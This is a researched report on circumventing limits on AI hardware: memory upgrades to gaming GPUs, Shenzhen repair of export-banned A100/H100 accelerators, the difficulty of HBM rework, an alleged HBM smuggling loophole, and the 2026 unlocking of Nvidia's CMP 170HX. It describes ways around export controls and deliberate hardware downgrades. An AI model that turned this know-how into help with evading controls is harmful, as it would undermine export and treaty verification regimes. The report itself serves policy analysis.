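Some cards can gain memory without a new board. The RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018, has eleven memory channels and eleven 1 GB chips. Replacing them with 2 GB chips gives 22 GB on the original board. In July 2026, *GPU repair service will upgrade the 11GB of VRAM* (Nasir, 2026) reported that a repair business was offering this upgrade. The work includes changing the strap resistors, tiny parts that identify the board's memory type to the GPU, so that the card supports new firmware. VIK-on had earlier doubled the memory of an 8 GB RTX 3070 in much the same way, by replacing its 1 GB chips with 2 GB ones.

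An owner would make the same kind of upgrade to reverse a downgrade in which an inspector had a card's memory chips replaced with smaller ones. If the card ran with the larger chips before the downgrade, Nvidia would already have signed firmware for them, so the owner would not need a leak.

The RTX 4080 is more like the RTX 4090. Its eight channels already have 2 GB chips, so it needs a clamshell board to reach 32 GB. Niederste-Berg's *Modding der GeForce RTX 4080* describes these 32 GB cards as flooding the Chinese market.

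| Card | Memory as sold | Memory after rework | How workshops can add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 channels × 1 chip × 1 GB = 11 GB | 11 × 1 × 2 GB = 22 GB | Larger chips on the original board |
| RTX 3090 | 12 × 2 × 1 GB = 24 GB | 12 × 2 × 2 GB = 48 GB | Larger chips, since the board is already clamshell |
| RTX 4080 | 8 × 1 × 2 GB = 16 GB | 8 × 2 × 2 GB = 32 GB | New clamshell board |
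| RTX 4090 | 12 × 1 × 2 GB = 24 GB | 12 × 2 × 2 GB = 48 GB | New clamshell board |

The customers include cloud businesses as well as hobbyists and small offices. Overclock3D's *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D and 32GB RTX 4080* reports that Chinese companies were using both models in servers for AI cloud computing. Doubling the memory of the RTX 4090D, Nvidia's slower version for China, doesn't restore its missing shading units, but a slightly slower GPU with 48 GB can run models that don't fit on a full RTX 4090. A buyer could thus get around part of the purpose of the restriction without restoring those units.

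### The repair shop that Gamers Nexus filmed

In 2025 the American hardware review channel Gamers Nexus travelled through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan to find out how restricted Nvidia hardware reaches Chinese users, and published a three-hour video about it on 17 August. The written version, *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), describes independent repair shops that salvage chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand to give them more memory than Nvidia's own products. This supports the idea that dead cards are one of the trade's sources of cheap GPUs.

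In one scene the shop converts a 24 GB RTX 4090 to 48 GB. It has to find its own board because Nvidia doesn't make a 48 GB version, according to the narration, which a viewer quotes in a forum thread started by AngleOff66. The people who do the soldering seem to worry very little about it. Gamers Nexus describes meeting a man who regarded removing and reballing a GPU as "no big deal".

In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Steve Burke, who runs Gamers Nexus, described the shop as an ordinary repair business with no deliberate role in smuggling. Its owner increases the memory of GPUs to make them more useful to AI customers, and some of the cards he works on happen to be under export control. Burke didn't know of any shop in the United States that could do the same memory work, though he said there might be one.

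He also said that the GPU itself is very resilient and seldom fails. The fault is usually in a small transistor or capacitor that costs about three cents. Burke realised only while editing the film that shops like this keep restricted chips in circulation that would otherwise go out of service.

The film shows that at least one small shop can do work that the earlier videos showed in factories. A government looking for technicians could recruit from small shops like this one as well as from electronics plants. The film is much less useful for estimating success rates, because it shows one conversion and not how many others the shop has ruined.

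Burke also objected that the export rules rate chips by TPP, which leaves out memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the time a chip takes to finish a real task. He thought a sensible measure would include all three. An RTX 4090 with 48 GB has the same TPP as one with 24 GB, so a treaty that used a similar measure would also miss the added memory.

### How well the 48 GB cards work

The most careful test is in *Testing the 4090 48GB*, by the pseudonymous blogger main-horse, who had temporary remote access to a server with seven of the cards. A modified card's firmware could report 48 GB of memory that the card does not have, so the blogger copied more than 24 GB of data to a card and back. The data was intact.

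The speed also matched a normal RTX 4090. In 16-bit arithmetic the card reached 170.3 trillion operations per second, about 3 per cent above Nvidia's figure of 165.2 trillion. To measure memory bandwidth, main-horse had the card generate text with a model of 13 billion parameters, a task in which reading the parameters from memory takes most of the time. The card read them at 931 gigabytes per second, against a theoretical maximum of 1,008. The model occupied 26.67 GB, so a standard RTX 4090 could not have held it. Nvidia's 48 GB card, the RTX 6000 Ada, reached about 850 gigabytes per second on the same task.

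A third test measured image generation, partly to check that the card was not an older GPU relabelled as an RTX 4090. At a resolution of 1024 by 1024, the modified card completed 3.36 steps per second, compared with 3.51 for a standard RTX 4090 and 2.8 for an RTX 6000 Ada. The blogger attributes the small gap between the two RTX 4090s to a change in the test's software settings. A short training run on the same image model gave the same results as an RTX 6000 Ada, although the blogger ran out of time before recording them properly.

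The cards worked less well together. Programmers outside Nvidia have written a driver patch that lets RTX 4090s read one another's memory directly over PCI Express. Without it, the data goes through the computer's main memory, which is slower. main-horse at first saw no reason why the patch should fail on the 48 GB cards, but later added a note calling this "horribly wrong". The patch doesn't work on them because of a limit on how much memory a card can expose to the rest of the machine. The extra memory therefore helps most when a model fits on one card, and much less when a developer trains a large model across many cards.

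Мой Компьютер tested the card's heat and stability with half an hour of demanding 3D graphics. The card held a fairly steady 2.7 GHz, with the GPU at 70 °C and the memory at 86 °C. The fan ran at over 5,000 rpm and reached 65 decibels, which the reviewer compared to an aeroplane. The card also ran Gemma 2, Google's 27-billion-parameter language model, without trouble. Zuhair considered an unverified board design certain to be flawed, but the defects he described were the noise and the unimpressive results in games.

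Both tests were short, and neither is good evidence of how long the cards last. The shop that lent Мой Компьютер its card also sells the model, so it had an incentive to pick a good one. A data centre would run such cards for months, and each card has twice the usual number of memory chips and solder joints that could fail. Hardware Corner warns that buyers get no official warranty, probably a used GPU, and workmanship that may vary from card to card. The cloud companies must have found the cards reliable enough to put into servers, but they have little reason to publish failure rates.

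### The RTX 5090 with 128 GB

The RTX 5090 has 16 memory channels, and one 2 GB chip on each gives the 32 GB that Nvidia sells. The same chips in a clamshell layout would give 64 GB, and 3 GB chips would give 96 GB. To reach 128 GB, a workshop would need 32 chips of 4 GB each:

16 channels × 2 chips × 4 GB = 128 GB

In September 2025, an X account called I_Leak_VN announced an RTX 5090 with 128 GB of memory, priced at $13,200. At the time, manufacturers offered GDDR7 only in 2 GB and 3 GB chips. HotHardware's *A GeForce RTX 5090 Modded With 128GB VRAM Commands An Eye-Watering Price* found no reports of any company developing or shipping a 4 GB version. The leaker referred to prototype "GDDR7X" memory, but that doesn't explain where a workshop would have found 32 prototype chips.

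The only evidence for the card was a screenshot of Nvidia's System Management Interface, a program that lists the GPUs in a machine and their memory. Anyone can edit such an image, and altered firmware might make a card report memory that isn't there. The driver version is also odd. Wccftech gives it as 550.144.03, but Nvidia's public Linux drivers did not support the RTX 5090 until the 570 series. The leaker also passed on claims from the card's builder but, when somebody asked for an introduction, said he didn't know the builder.

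Nobody has published a photograph of the 128 GB card's board or an independent test. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* listed it among the "absurd rumors" about Chinese modifications. An earlier story about a 96 GB RTX 4090 has the same problem, since its 24 memory positions would also each need a 4 GB chip. Wccftech describes that card as a one-off.

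### The RTX 5090 with 96 GB

A 96 GB version is much easier to believe. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 uses the same GB202 die with 96 GB of GDDR7, so the die can support that much memory and the 3 GB chips exist. The workshop would need a two-sided board and modified firmware, as with the RTX 4090.

On 11 September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Shenzhen Suqiao Intelligent Technology, a Chinese hardware manufacturer, was advertising such a card on Alibaba for $3,888. The price is the main reason for doubt. Standard RTX 5090s cost more than $5,000 in the United States that month, so the donor card alone would probably have cost the company more than it was asking for the finished product.

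Memory would add to the loss. An RTX 4090 conversion reuses the donor card's twelve chips, but a 96 GB RTX 5090 cannot use any of the original card's sixteen 2 GB chips because it needs 32 chips of 3 GB each. Even at $24 each, the price VIK-on quoted in 2025 for smaller chips of an older type, they would cost $768. Cheap GPUs from dead cards could reduce the loss, but a company with a working 96 GB card would have little reason to sell it for less than a quarter of the price of an RTX PRO 6000. The advertised price may only be meant to attract enquiries.

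A second offer appeared on Goofish in November 2026, and VIK-on shared it. TecStudio's *RTX 5090 modificada aparece à venda com 96 GB de memória* (2026) reports that the seller is based in Changsha and deals only with companies. The listed price of 6,488,888 yuan, around $900,000, is a placeholder for private negotiation. Buyers must sign a confidentiality agreement and can test the card only through verified intermediaries. The package includes circuit diagrams for the board and altered firmware to unlock the extra memory, so the seller may be offering a way to manufacture the cards, not just a single card.

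The photograph shows Samsung memory on both faces of the board. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) counts sixteen 3 GB chips, which would make only 48 GB, so the count presumably covers one face. The article also reports VIK-on's opinion that the card is based on the RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, a workstation card sold with 96 GB. If the seller put an RTX 5090 GPU on a genuine workstation board, that would make commercial sense only if the board's own GPU had died. If the seller copied the board design instead, other factories could do the same. Either way, the GPU would still need firmware that accepts 96 GB on a chip with the RTX 5090's device ID.

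TecStudio, relying on Wccftech, wrote on 12 November 2026 that nobody had yet published a test of a fully working 96 GB RTX 5090. Independent testers have measured the 48 GB RTX 4090, and a film crew has watched a shop make one, but the evidence for the 96 GB card still comes from two sellers describing their own products.

Workshops may lack the firmware for a 96 GB RTX 5090, because the 2022 breach happened about three years before Nvidia released the RTX 5090. But missing firmware can't be the whole explanation if reports of a 32 GB RTX 5080 are right. That card belongs to the same generation, and TechSpot thinks its modders probably used the same leaked information. If so, the obstacle to the 96 GB card may be the cost of the GPU and 32 scarce memory chips, which would matter a great deal to a workshop but much less to a government.

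## Repairing banned A100 and H100 accelerators, and where board repair stops

The A100 and H100 have their memory sealed inside the package at the factory, beside the die, whereas the RTX 4090's is on the board, where a workshop can reach it. A small industry in Shenzhen still repairs A100s and H100s, because many parts outside the package can fail.

### The repair firms in Shenzhen

In July 2025, Che Pan and Casey Hall of Reuters reported that around a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia accelerators that the United States had barred from export there. Their article, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (carried by BNN Bloomberg), relies mainly on two unnamed firms in Shenzhen. Both said they mostly fix H100s, along with A100s and other chips.

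The larger firm grew out of a business that had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years. Its owners started repairing AI chips in late 2024 and soon had enough orders to set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 a month. The smaller firm had been renting out GPUs before it moved into repairs in 2025. It says it can repair up to 200 a month, a capacity it built up in about half a year.

Owners have few other repair options. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a GPU that fails under warranty, which normally lasts three years. At the time of the article, Nvidia could not legally repair or replace restricted products in China, although Chinese law lets anyone there buy, sell or repair them. Industry sources said that some of the country's A100s and H100s had been running around the clock for years and were failing more often. They estimated that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five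 years before needing repair.

The larger firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, depending on the fault. The smaller one charges about 10 per cent of the GPU's original selling price, which gives the same range if the chips first sold for 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. A new server with eight H20s, the weaker accelerator that Nvidia designed for China, cost more than a million yuan, or at least 125,000 yuan per GPU. Even a 20,000-yuan repair therefore cost about a sixth as much as a legal replacement, and developers who train large models prefer the H100 to the H20.

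An Nvidia spokesperson said that only the company and its authorised partners could provide the support customers need, and called using restricted products without that support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair prices seem inconsistent with the economic claim. The technical claim is harder to judge because neither repair firm gave a success rate or said how long its repairs last. Nvidia also has an interest in discouraging buyers from using a market it doesn't control.

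### How many accelerators the trade can repair

If all twelve firms repaired between 200 and 500 chips a month, the yearly total would be:

12 firms × 200 chips × 12 months = 28,800

12 firms × 500 chips × 12 months = 72,000

TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* extrapolates from the same Reuters figures. The result is an upper range rather than a count, because both firms gave the most they could repair in a month, which may be well above what they usually repair. They are also the only firms whose size anyone reported, and a company that advertises its test facilities on social media is probably bigger than most of its competitors. The figure of a dozen firms comes from the same two sources.

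Together, the two firms repair up to 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year. If the other ten each repaired 50 a month, the whole trade would repair up to 14,400 a year, half the lower figure above.

The number of chips in use also limits how many repairs these firms can do. If each chip needs a repair every two to five years, 72,000 repairs a year would require 144,000 to 360,000 chips, even if every failure went to one of these firms. China may well have that many, since Nvidia sold the A100 there legally for more than two years before the ban and smugglers have brought in more. But some owners must have their own technicians, and others will throw a dead chip away or sell it for parts.

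The larger firm's test room imitates a customer's data centre and can hold 256 servers, or 2,048 GPUs at eight per server. At 500 repairs a month, every repaired chip could stay there for four months, so the room is probably far from full or also used for other work.

A repairer needs whole servers to test its work, because some faults only show up when GPUs work together. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 855 days of error records from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. Across the machine, errors in the NVLink connections between GPUs occurred every 6.9 hours on average, and two-thirds of them made a user's job fail. The causes include faulty connectors and poor installation, which a bench test of one GPU could easily miss.

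### Newer chips since 2025

The Reuters figures are from July 2025, when traders already said demand was moving to the B200, a chip from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper (the H100 and H200). A server with eight B200s cost more than three million yuan in China, or at least 375,000 yuan per GPU.

Prices have since risen. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a rack of B300s, a later Blackwell chip, at $2.8 million in November. Nvidia was also limiting how much its overseas cloud partners could rent to Chinese customers, which made hardware inside China more valuable. Later that month, *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported that restricted Blackwell systems had turned up in the country.

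Hopper chips became somewhat easier to get legally. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first licensed H200s in August. Their US licences reportedly cover up to 100,000 chips each, but most of those must stay outside the mainland. Companies that already own H100s therefore have good reason to keep them running.

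Higher prices give repairers a reason to learn Blackwell systems, but the hardware's presence in China doesn't show that anyone there can fix it. Power regulators and connectors fail in much the same way in every generation. Testing is harder, because Nvidia sells many Blackwell GPUs in liquid-cooled racks that link dozens of them together. To reproduce a customer's conditions, a repairer may need to buy an entire rack at black-market prices.

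### Faults outside the package

The firms' services include software tests, fan repairs, diagnosis and repair of circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacement of broken parts, according to BNN Bloomberg. Several of these jobs need very little skill. For example, the A100 and H100 are cooled by the server's fans and have none of their own, so a fan repair is server maintenance and requires no soldering.

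Power faults take more knowledge to repair. An H100 module can draw 700 watts, and if one of its voltage regulators fails, the GPU won't start even if the package is undamaged. The repairer measures voltages across the board to find the failed part, then replaces it. Steve Burke's remark that the failed part is usually a three-cent transistor or capacitor fits this kind of fault. When a shop charges 10,000 yuan for such a repair, the fee is for the diagnosis.

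Connectors are also replaceable. The H100 module plugs into its carrier board through dense connectors on its underside, and careless handling can bend or break their contacts. Replacing a connector takes careful and even heating.

A board with burnt or broken copper inside may be beyond repair, but the shop can still save the accelerator by moving the package to another board, as the RTX 4090 factories do. The new board could come from an accelerator whose package has died, so two dead H100s can in principle make one that works. Gamers Nexus spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships only the GPUs to Chinese companies, in breach of US export law. Those companies evidently don't consider the boards worth the cost of shipping.

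A repaired H100 has the same die and memory as before, so the firmware Nvidia signed for it still works, whereas the 48 GB RTX 4090 depends on leaked firmware.

The same skills would let an owner undo many board-level downgrades. If inspectors removed power regulators or connectors from a stock of H100s, a repair shop could put them back. This would probably be easier than ordinary repair, which normally starts with a dead board and an unknown fault, because the owner would know which parts were missing and every board would be missing the same ones. A shop that repairs a few hundred boards a month may therefore be able to restore more downgraded boards than that in the same time.

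### When the memory fails

The "GPU memory" repairs on the firms' list could mean very different jobs depending on the card. Some data-centre cards, such as Nvidia's A40 and L40, have GDDR memory, and a technician can replace a faulty chip on the board. That isn't possible on an A100 or H100, and Reuters did not report what the firms do about memory faults in those models.

The chips can handle some of these faults themselves. Their memory has spare rows, and Cui and colleagues describe how the GPU substitutes one when an ordinary row develops an uncorrectable error. Together with the chip's other protections, this limited the effect on running programs in about 70 per cent of such cases. But each section of memory has a limited number of spares. When they run out, the substitution fails, and Delta's engineers replace any GPU that keeps reporting this failure. A repair shop can reset the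 chip and test whether the fault has gone, but it can't add spare rows.

It isn't clear how many broken accelerators have bad memory. In *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025), Patel, Xie and Bennett of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis write that HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures, according to data from the largest cloud companies. On Delta, however, the average time between memory errors was more than 30 times that between errors in the rest of the GPU hardware.

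The two sources partly measure different things. The Delta study counts logged errors, and engineers can clear many of those by restarting the machine. Its most troublesome component was the GPU System Processor, a small controller inside the GPU. One fault there put a server out of use for 23 hours, but a reboot fixed it. GPUs that a reboot can fix don't go to repair shops, so the cloud companies' experience of failed chips is probably closer to what the Shenzhen firms see. Delta also had a gentler workload than many AI data centres, its H100s were still new and mostly idle, and about a third of its GPUs were A40s, which have no HBM. However, SemiAnalysis gives no figures for its claim. If it is right, board repair may not be able to fix a large share of dead H100s.

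### Why HBM is so much harder to replace than GDDR

A GDDR6X chip has 180 solder balls, about 0.75 millimetres apart. When a technician replaces a chip, its neighbours are far enough away that the heat doesn't damage them, and a mistake usually ruins one memory chip or, at worst, the board.

More than 1,000 wires connect an HBM3E stack to the GPU die through the interposer underneath, and Patel and colleagues note that the stack needs further connections for power and control. The vertical connections inside a stack are around 40 micrometres apart, nearly twenty times closer together than the balls of a GDDR chip. The machines that bond the layers must align them to within a few micrometres, and sometimes to less than one.

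To replace a stack, a repairer would have to take the package off the board, cut away the hard resin around the stack, and separate the stack from the interposer. Manufacturers also strengthen the tiny solder joints by filling the gaps between them with another resin. Heat melts the solder but not the cured resin, so pulling at the stack can tear contacts off the interposer. The repairer would then have to clean thousands of contacts and place a new stack accurately on all of them.

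Each of these steps is riskier because one interposer carries the wiring for every memory stack and the GPU die, so a crack in it can ruin the whole accelerator. A repair shop can't simply replace the interposer, as the conversion factories do with boards, because the H100's die is attached to it by joints as fine as those under the memory.

Heat is another problem. The solder under the stack melts at over 200 °C, and the neighbouring parts are within millimetres, on a slab of silicon that conducts heat well, so their joints could melt too. Memory dies tolerate heat poorly, and uneven heating can warp the package.

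Even a very low failure rate per joint adds up over so many connections. Suppose that one joint in 10,000 fails. A GDDR chip with 180 joints would then come out perfect about 98 per cent of the time. For an HBM stack with 4,000 joints, including those for power, the figure would be 67 per cent:

0.9999^180 ≈ 0.98

0.9999^4,000 ≈ 0.67

This estimate assumes that every joint matters and that failures are independent. It also leaves out damage to the rest of the package, so a repairer with the same failure rate per joint as with GDDR would still ruin at least a third of the accelerators.

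Factories that assemble these packages have the right machines, but they also struggle with faulty memory. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Updates Policy, Requires Full Testing of HBM Stacks* (2025), citing the South Korean outlet TheElec, reports that memory makers used to send stacks to packaging plants without fully testing them. One bad stack could ruin an entire package, so Nvidia began to require full tests beforehand. A bad stack would have been a much smaller problem if the plants could have replaced it cheaply. Patterson's *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say* (2026) reports that analysts still see yield risks and high scrap costs in the process that TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of Nvidia's accelerators, uses to attach HBM.

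Replacement is still physically possible. A government could equip a laboratory to open packages one at a time, and the laboratory might save a few, but each failure could destroy a working GPU die.

Newer packages have more parts that can fail. Blackwell joins two large dies and eight HBM stacks in one GPU, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes stacks with twelve memory dies on top of a base die. Eight of those stacks and the two GPU dies make 106 pieces of silicon in one package, not counting the interposer.

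Manufacturers are also making the joints smaller. SemiAnalysis describes Intel's tests of packages with joints 25 micrometres apart. It notes that below this spacing, each joint has so little solder that short circuits and broken connections become much more likely. Later memory may have no solder between its layers. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* describes a method that joins the dies directly, though memory makers have put it off because it is expensive and needs new equipment.

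### Memory shipped to China in packages meant to come apart

One reported smuggling scheme seems to contradict all this, because it involved removing HBM from packages in large numbers. In December 2024 the US government restricted exports of advanced HBM to China. The rule covered separate stacks but not memory already built into a chip with low enough computing performance.

The following April, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) alleged in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that companies were exploiting this gap. By their account, CoAsia Electronics, a distributor of Samsung's HBM, supplied stacks to the chip design company Faraday. Faraday had the packaging company SPIL mount the memory beside a cheap logic die, then shipped the packages to China, where the buyers could desolder the stacks. China needed this memory for its own accelerators, chiefly Huawei's Ascend chips.

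According to the article, the companies made the memory very easy to remove, perhaps by using weak solder that melts at a low temperature. This is the most important detail for rework, but the article introduces it with "we think". The evidence for the trade as a whole is also indirect, since it rests on a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue just after the export controls took effect.

In August 2025, SemiAnalysis's *Scaling the Memory Wall* still described the shipments as continuing. A month later, its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) said they had probably stopped, citing the companies' return to normal revenues, and credited SemiAnalysis's own exposure of the scheme. It called the products that had carried the memory "non-functional chips".

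AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) confirms that the rule had this gap but says only that the scheme "reportedly" happened. It urges BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean suppliers knowingly broke the controls. There is therefore good public evidence for the loophole but much weaker evidence that the trade took place. Neither SemiAnalysis nor AI Frontiers says how many stacks survived removal or shows that any ended up in a working accelerator.

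The scheme could have supplied at most about an eighth of China's HBM, based on SemiAnalysis's own estimates. By September 2025, the firm estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. That leaves 1.6 million from all other suppliers and routes, including any stacks from dismantled packages. At eight stacks per chip, they would be enough for 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. Most of the memory came from stockpiling, including 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement.

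Even if the whole allegation is true, including the weak solder, the workers in China would have had a much easier job than repairing an H100, because only the memory had to survive. They could crack the interposer and overheat the logic die, since both were scrap once the package had crossed the border. If the supplier had designed the package to come apart, it would also have left out the strong joints and resin that hold a normal accelerator together.

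Someone replacing a bad memory stack in an H100 has to remove it without damaging the rest of the package, then fit a new one among the finished parts. The recovered stacks didn't require this. A packaging plant could test each one, discard the failures, and mount the rest on new interposers beside new dies, much as it would with new memory from Samsung. Patel and colleagues report that two Chinese companies, JCET and Tongfu, are expanding their capacity for this kind of packaging. Such plants could help China make new accelerators from recovered memory, but they wouldn't add memory to the accelerators it already has.

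A treaty that limited a country's supply of HBM would therefore need to count memory inside other products, even products that looked useless. A limit on a finished accelerator would be harder to undo if the maker had left some of the memory out of the package. If the maker had included the memory but disabled it, an owner would have to get past the firmware or fuses to restore it, but wouldn't need to open the package.

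## The CMP 170HX, an A100 chip cut down by Nvidia and restored by outsiders

Nvidia has sold an accelerator of this kind, the CMP 170HX, with most of its memory sealed in the package but switched off. Nvidia launched it on 1 September 2021 at $4,299, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*. It was for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded people for repeatedly running a calculation on their own hardware. The card has the same GA100 die as the A100, but Nvidia limited it so heavily that it was no substitute for an A100 in AI or scientific work.

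The CMP 170HX is the closest existing test of whether a deliberate downgrade can be undone. Nvidia controlled the whole design and could put limits anywhere in it. The buyers then had the cards with no inspectors present, and could gain a lot by restoring them.

### What Nvidia limited

Nvidia sold the card with 8 or 10 GB of usable memory, while the A100 has 40 or 80 GB. It left the bandwidth almost unchanged, because mining requires very fast memory but not much of it. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a review of the 8 GB version with tests from October 2023, measured 1,355 gigabytes per second, nearly the same as an A100 of that period. The card still uses 4,096 data lines, enough for four full stacks of HBM, but can access only a small part of each stack.

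The harshest limit was on arithmetic. Neural networks rely mostly on one operation, the multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. With 32-bit numbers (FP32), the card managed only 0.39 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS), which the reviewer found slower than a GPU from 15 years earlier. TechPowerUp calculates that its active units should reach 12.63 TFLOPS, so Nvidia had apparently slowed them by a factor of 32:

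12.63 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.39

Multiplications and additions done separately ran much faster, at 6.25 TFLOPS. Integer arithmetic, which mining uses, reached 12.5 trillion operations per second.

Nvidia also disabled many of the die's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units. The GA100 has 128. An A100 uses 108 and the mining card 70, according to Ernicke's article *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* on the German site ComputerBase.

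Finally, Nvidia limited the card's connections to other hardware. The PCI Express (PCIe) connection ran at the speed of the standard's first generation, about 0.25 gigabytes per second per lane, and used only four of its 16 lanes. The A100 uses all 16 at fourth-generation speed, about 2 gigabytes per second per lane. The CMP 170HX also had no working NVLink.

| Feature | CMP 170HX as sold | A100 | Where the limit was |
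|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 or 10 GB | 40 or 80 GB | Firmware and fuses |
| FP32 multiply-add | 0.39 TFLOPS | 19.5 TFLOPS | Mostly firmware and fuses |
| Active multiprocessors | 70 | 108 | Fuses |
| PCIe speed per lane | 0.25 GB/s | About 2 GB/s | Firmware and fuses |
| PCIe lanes | 4 | 16 | Board |
| NVLink | None | Yes | Board and fuses |

The reviewer could not tell in 2023 which of the chip's limits came from fuses and which from firmware. Most depended on both. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) explains that the fuses recorded the limits and a protected part of the firmware read and enforced them. The order in which outsiders later removed the limits helps to distinguish the role of the fuses from that of the firmware. Software was enough to remove a limit if the firmware ultimately controlled it, while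 limits that depended more directly on the fuses required a physical attack.

### The parts missing from the board

The reviewer took the card apart and found a board almost identical to the 40 GB A100's. Leaked circuit diagrams for the A100 matched the board down to the part labels, and the reviewer used them to repair a broken card. The main difference was that Nvidia had left some parts off, including the chips for NVLink, some of the power regulators, and the capacitors for 12 of the 16 PCIe lanes.

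Each PCIe lane sends its signal through a pair of tiny capacitors. Without them the lane doesn't work, and the card runs on the remaining lanes. King of Computer Media counts 24 missing capacitors, which a technician can solder on by hand. The job is much smaller than moving a GPU package to another board, and it needs no firmware and no help from Nvidia.

The missing capacitors are a board-level downgrade in the strict sense, and owners could reverse it from the day the card went on sale. The reviewer called the fix trivial but didn't bother with it, because each lane would still have run at first-generation speed:

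4 lanes × 0.25 GB/s = 1 GB/s

16 lanes × 0.25 GB/s = 4 GB/s

16 lanes × 2 GB/s = 32 GB/s

The missing capacitors cut PCIe bandwidth by a factor of four, and the limit inside the chip cuts it by another factor of eight, for a 32-fold reduction in total. Owners of other mining cards in the series had reported adding the capacitors successfully. By 2026 some buyers were getting CMP 170HX cards with all 16 lanes already connected.

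The reviewer also found a way around the arithmetic limit without modifying the card. FluidX3D, a program that simulates the flow of liquids and gases, normally relies on the multiply-add. Changing two lines of its code made it multiply and add in separate steps, which raised its speed on the card from 2,276 to 7,681 million cell updates per second, compared with 8,526 on a real A100. This worked because the simulation spends most of its time waiting for memory. It would have done little for large AI models, which need far more arithmetic and more than 8 GB of memory. Still, a regulator who slows down one operation has to expect programmers to use others.

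### How the other limits fell in 2026

The limits inside the chip held for nearly five years. The 2023 review described modifying the card's firmware as impossible for the foreseeable future, because the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on it. Hackers had recently bypassed that check on an older generation of gaming cards, but their method did not work on the A100's generation.

In June 2026 Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*. According to King of Computer Media, Pry lifted the limits on arithmetic and memory and part of the limit on PCIe speed, using only software and without Nvidia's signing key. A flaw in the chip's security firmware made this possible. A physical attack later defeated limits that the software method had not.

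Owners were running cards with 64 GB by July. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* described CMP Unlocker, a free program that raised the 8 GB version's memory to 64 GB and the 10 GB version's to 40 GB without soldering. Popular AI's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (2026) adds that the change is reversible and that other programmers continued the project after its author, Amogh Munikote, stopped working on it in late November.

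Oddly, the 10 GB card, the version sold with more memory, ended up with less. King of Computer Media reports that Pry got 80 GB from one and checked it by writing data to every address and reading it back. But according to Popular AI, when other owners made 10 GB cards show 80 GB, programs froze or failed once they used more than about 40 GB. The hardware researcher Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, also puts the 10 GB version's memory at about 40 GB. The cards may vary between batches, but owners seem able to rely on only 40 GB.

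Pry found no way to remove several limits in software, including those on third-generation PCIe speed and the memory's built-in error correction, but he did not claim that none existed. On 10 November 2026, five months after his paper, Kate reported turning 8 GB cards into what she considered effectively 80 GB A100s. She had told Nvidia beforehand, and decided to publish after another researcher independently found the same weakness.

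The locks were probably easier to break than the five-year delay suggests, because for most of that time few people had a reason to try. Miners had no use for more memory, and the cards became surplus after Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. Interest grew when people wanted to run large AI models at home and memory became scarce and expensive. Nobody has published how many hours Pry and the others spent, although Kate says many people had spent much of their time studying the chip. A government could have assigned a team to the work in 2021.

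A tool that ordinary owners could download appeared less than three months after Pry's paper. Popular AI reports that on 15 November, five days after Kate published her 80 GB result, a hobbyist repeated it after nearly 15 hours of work with help from AI coding tools.

### What the software-unlocked cards can do

The best measurements of the software unlock come from a test of eight rented cards in July 2026, which a user posted in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Each card had 64 GB of usable memory and passed a full check of it. The results differed by less than 2.5 per cent between cards.

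The table compares them with the 2023 measurements of a locked card and with the rated figures for an 80 GB A100. FP16 and BF16 are 16-bit number formats that most AI models run in, and INT8 means 8-bit whole numbers. In these formats, the figures for the A100 and the unlocked card refer to their tensor cores, which are circuits designed to multiply matrices.

| Measure | Locked, 2023 | Software-unlocked, July 2026 | A100 80 GB, rated |
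|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,355 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s | 1,935 GB/s |
| FP32 | 0.39 TFLOPS | 12.6 TFLOPS | 19.5 TFLOPS |
| FP16 | 42 TFLOPS | 162.7 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS |
| BF16 | – | 171.4 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS |
| INT8 | – | 44.1 trillion per second | 624 trillion per second |
| PCIe | 0.85 GB/s | About 1 GB/s | About 32 GB/s |

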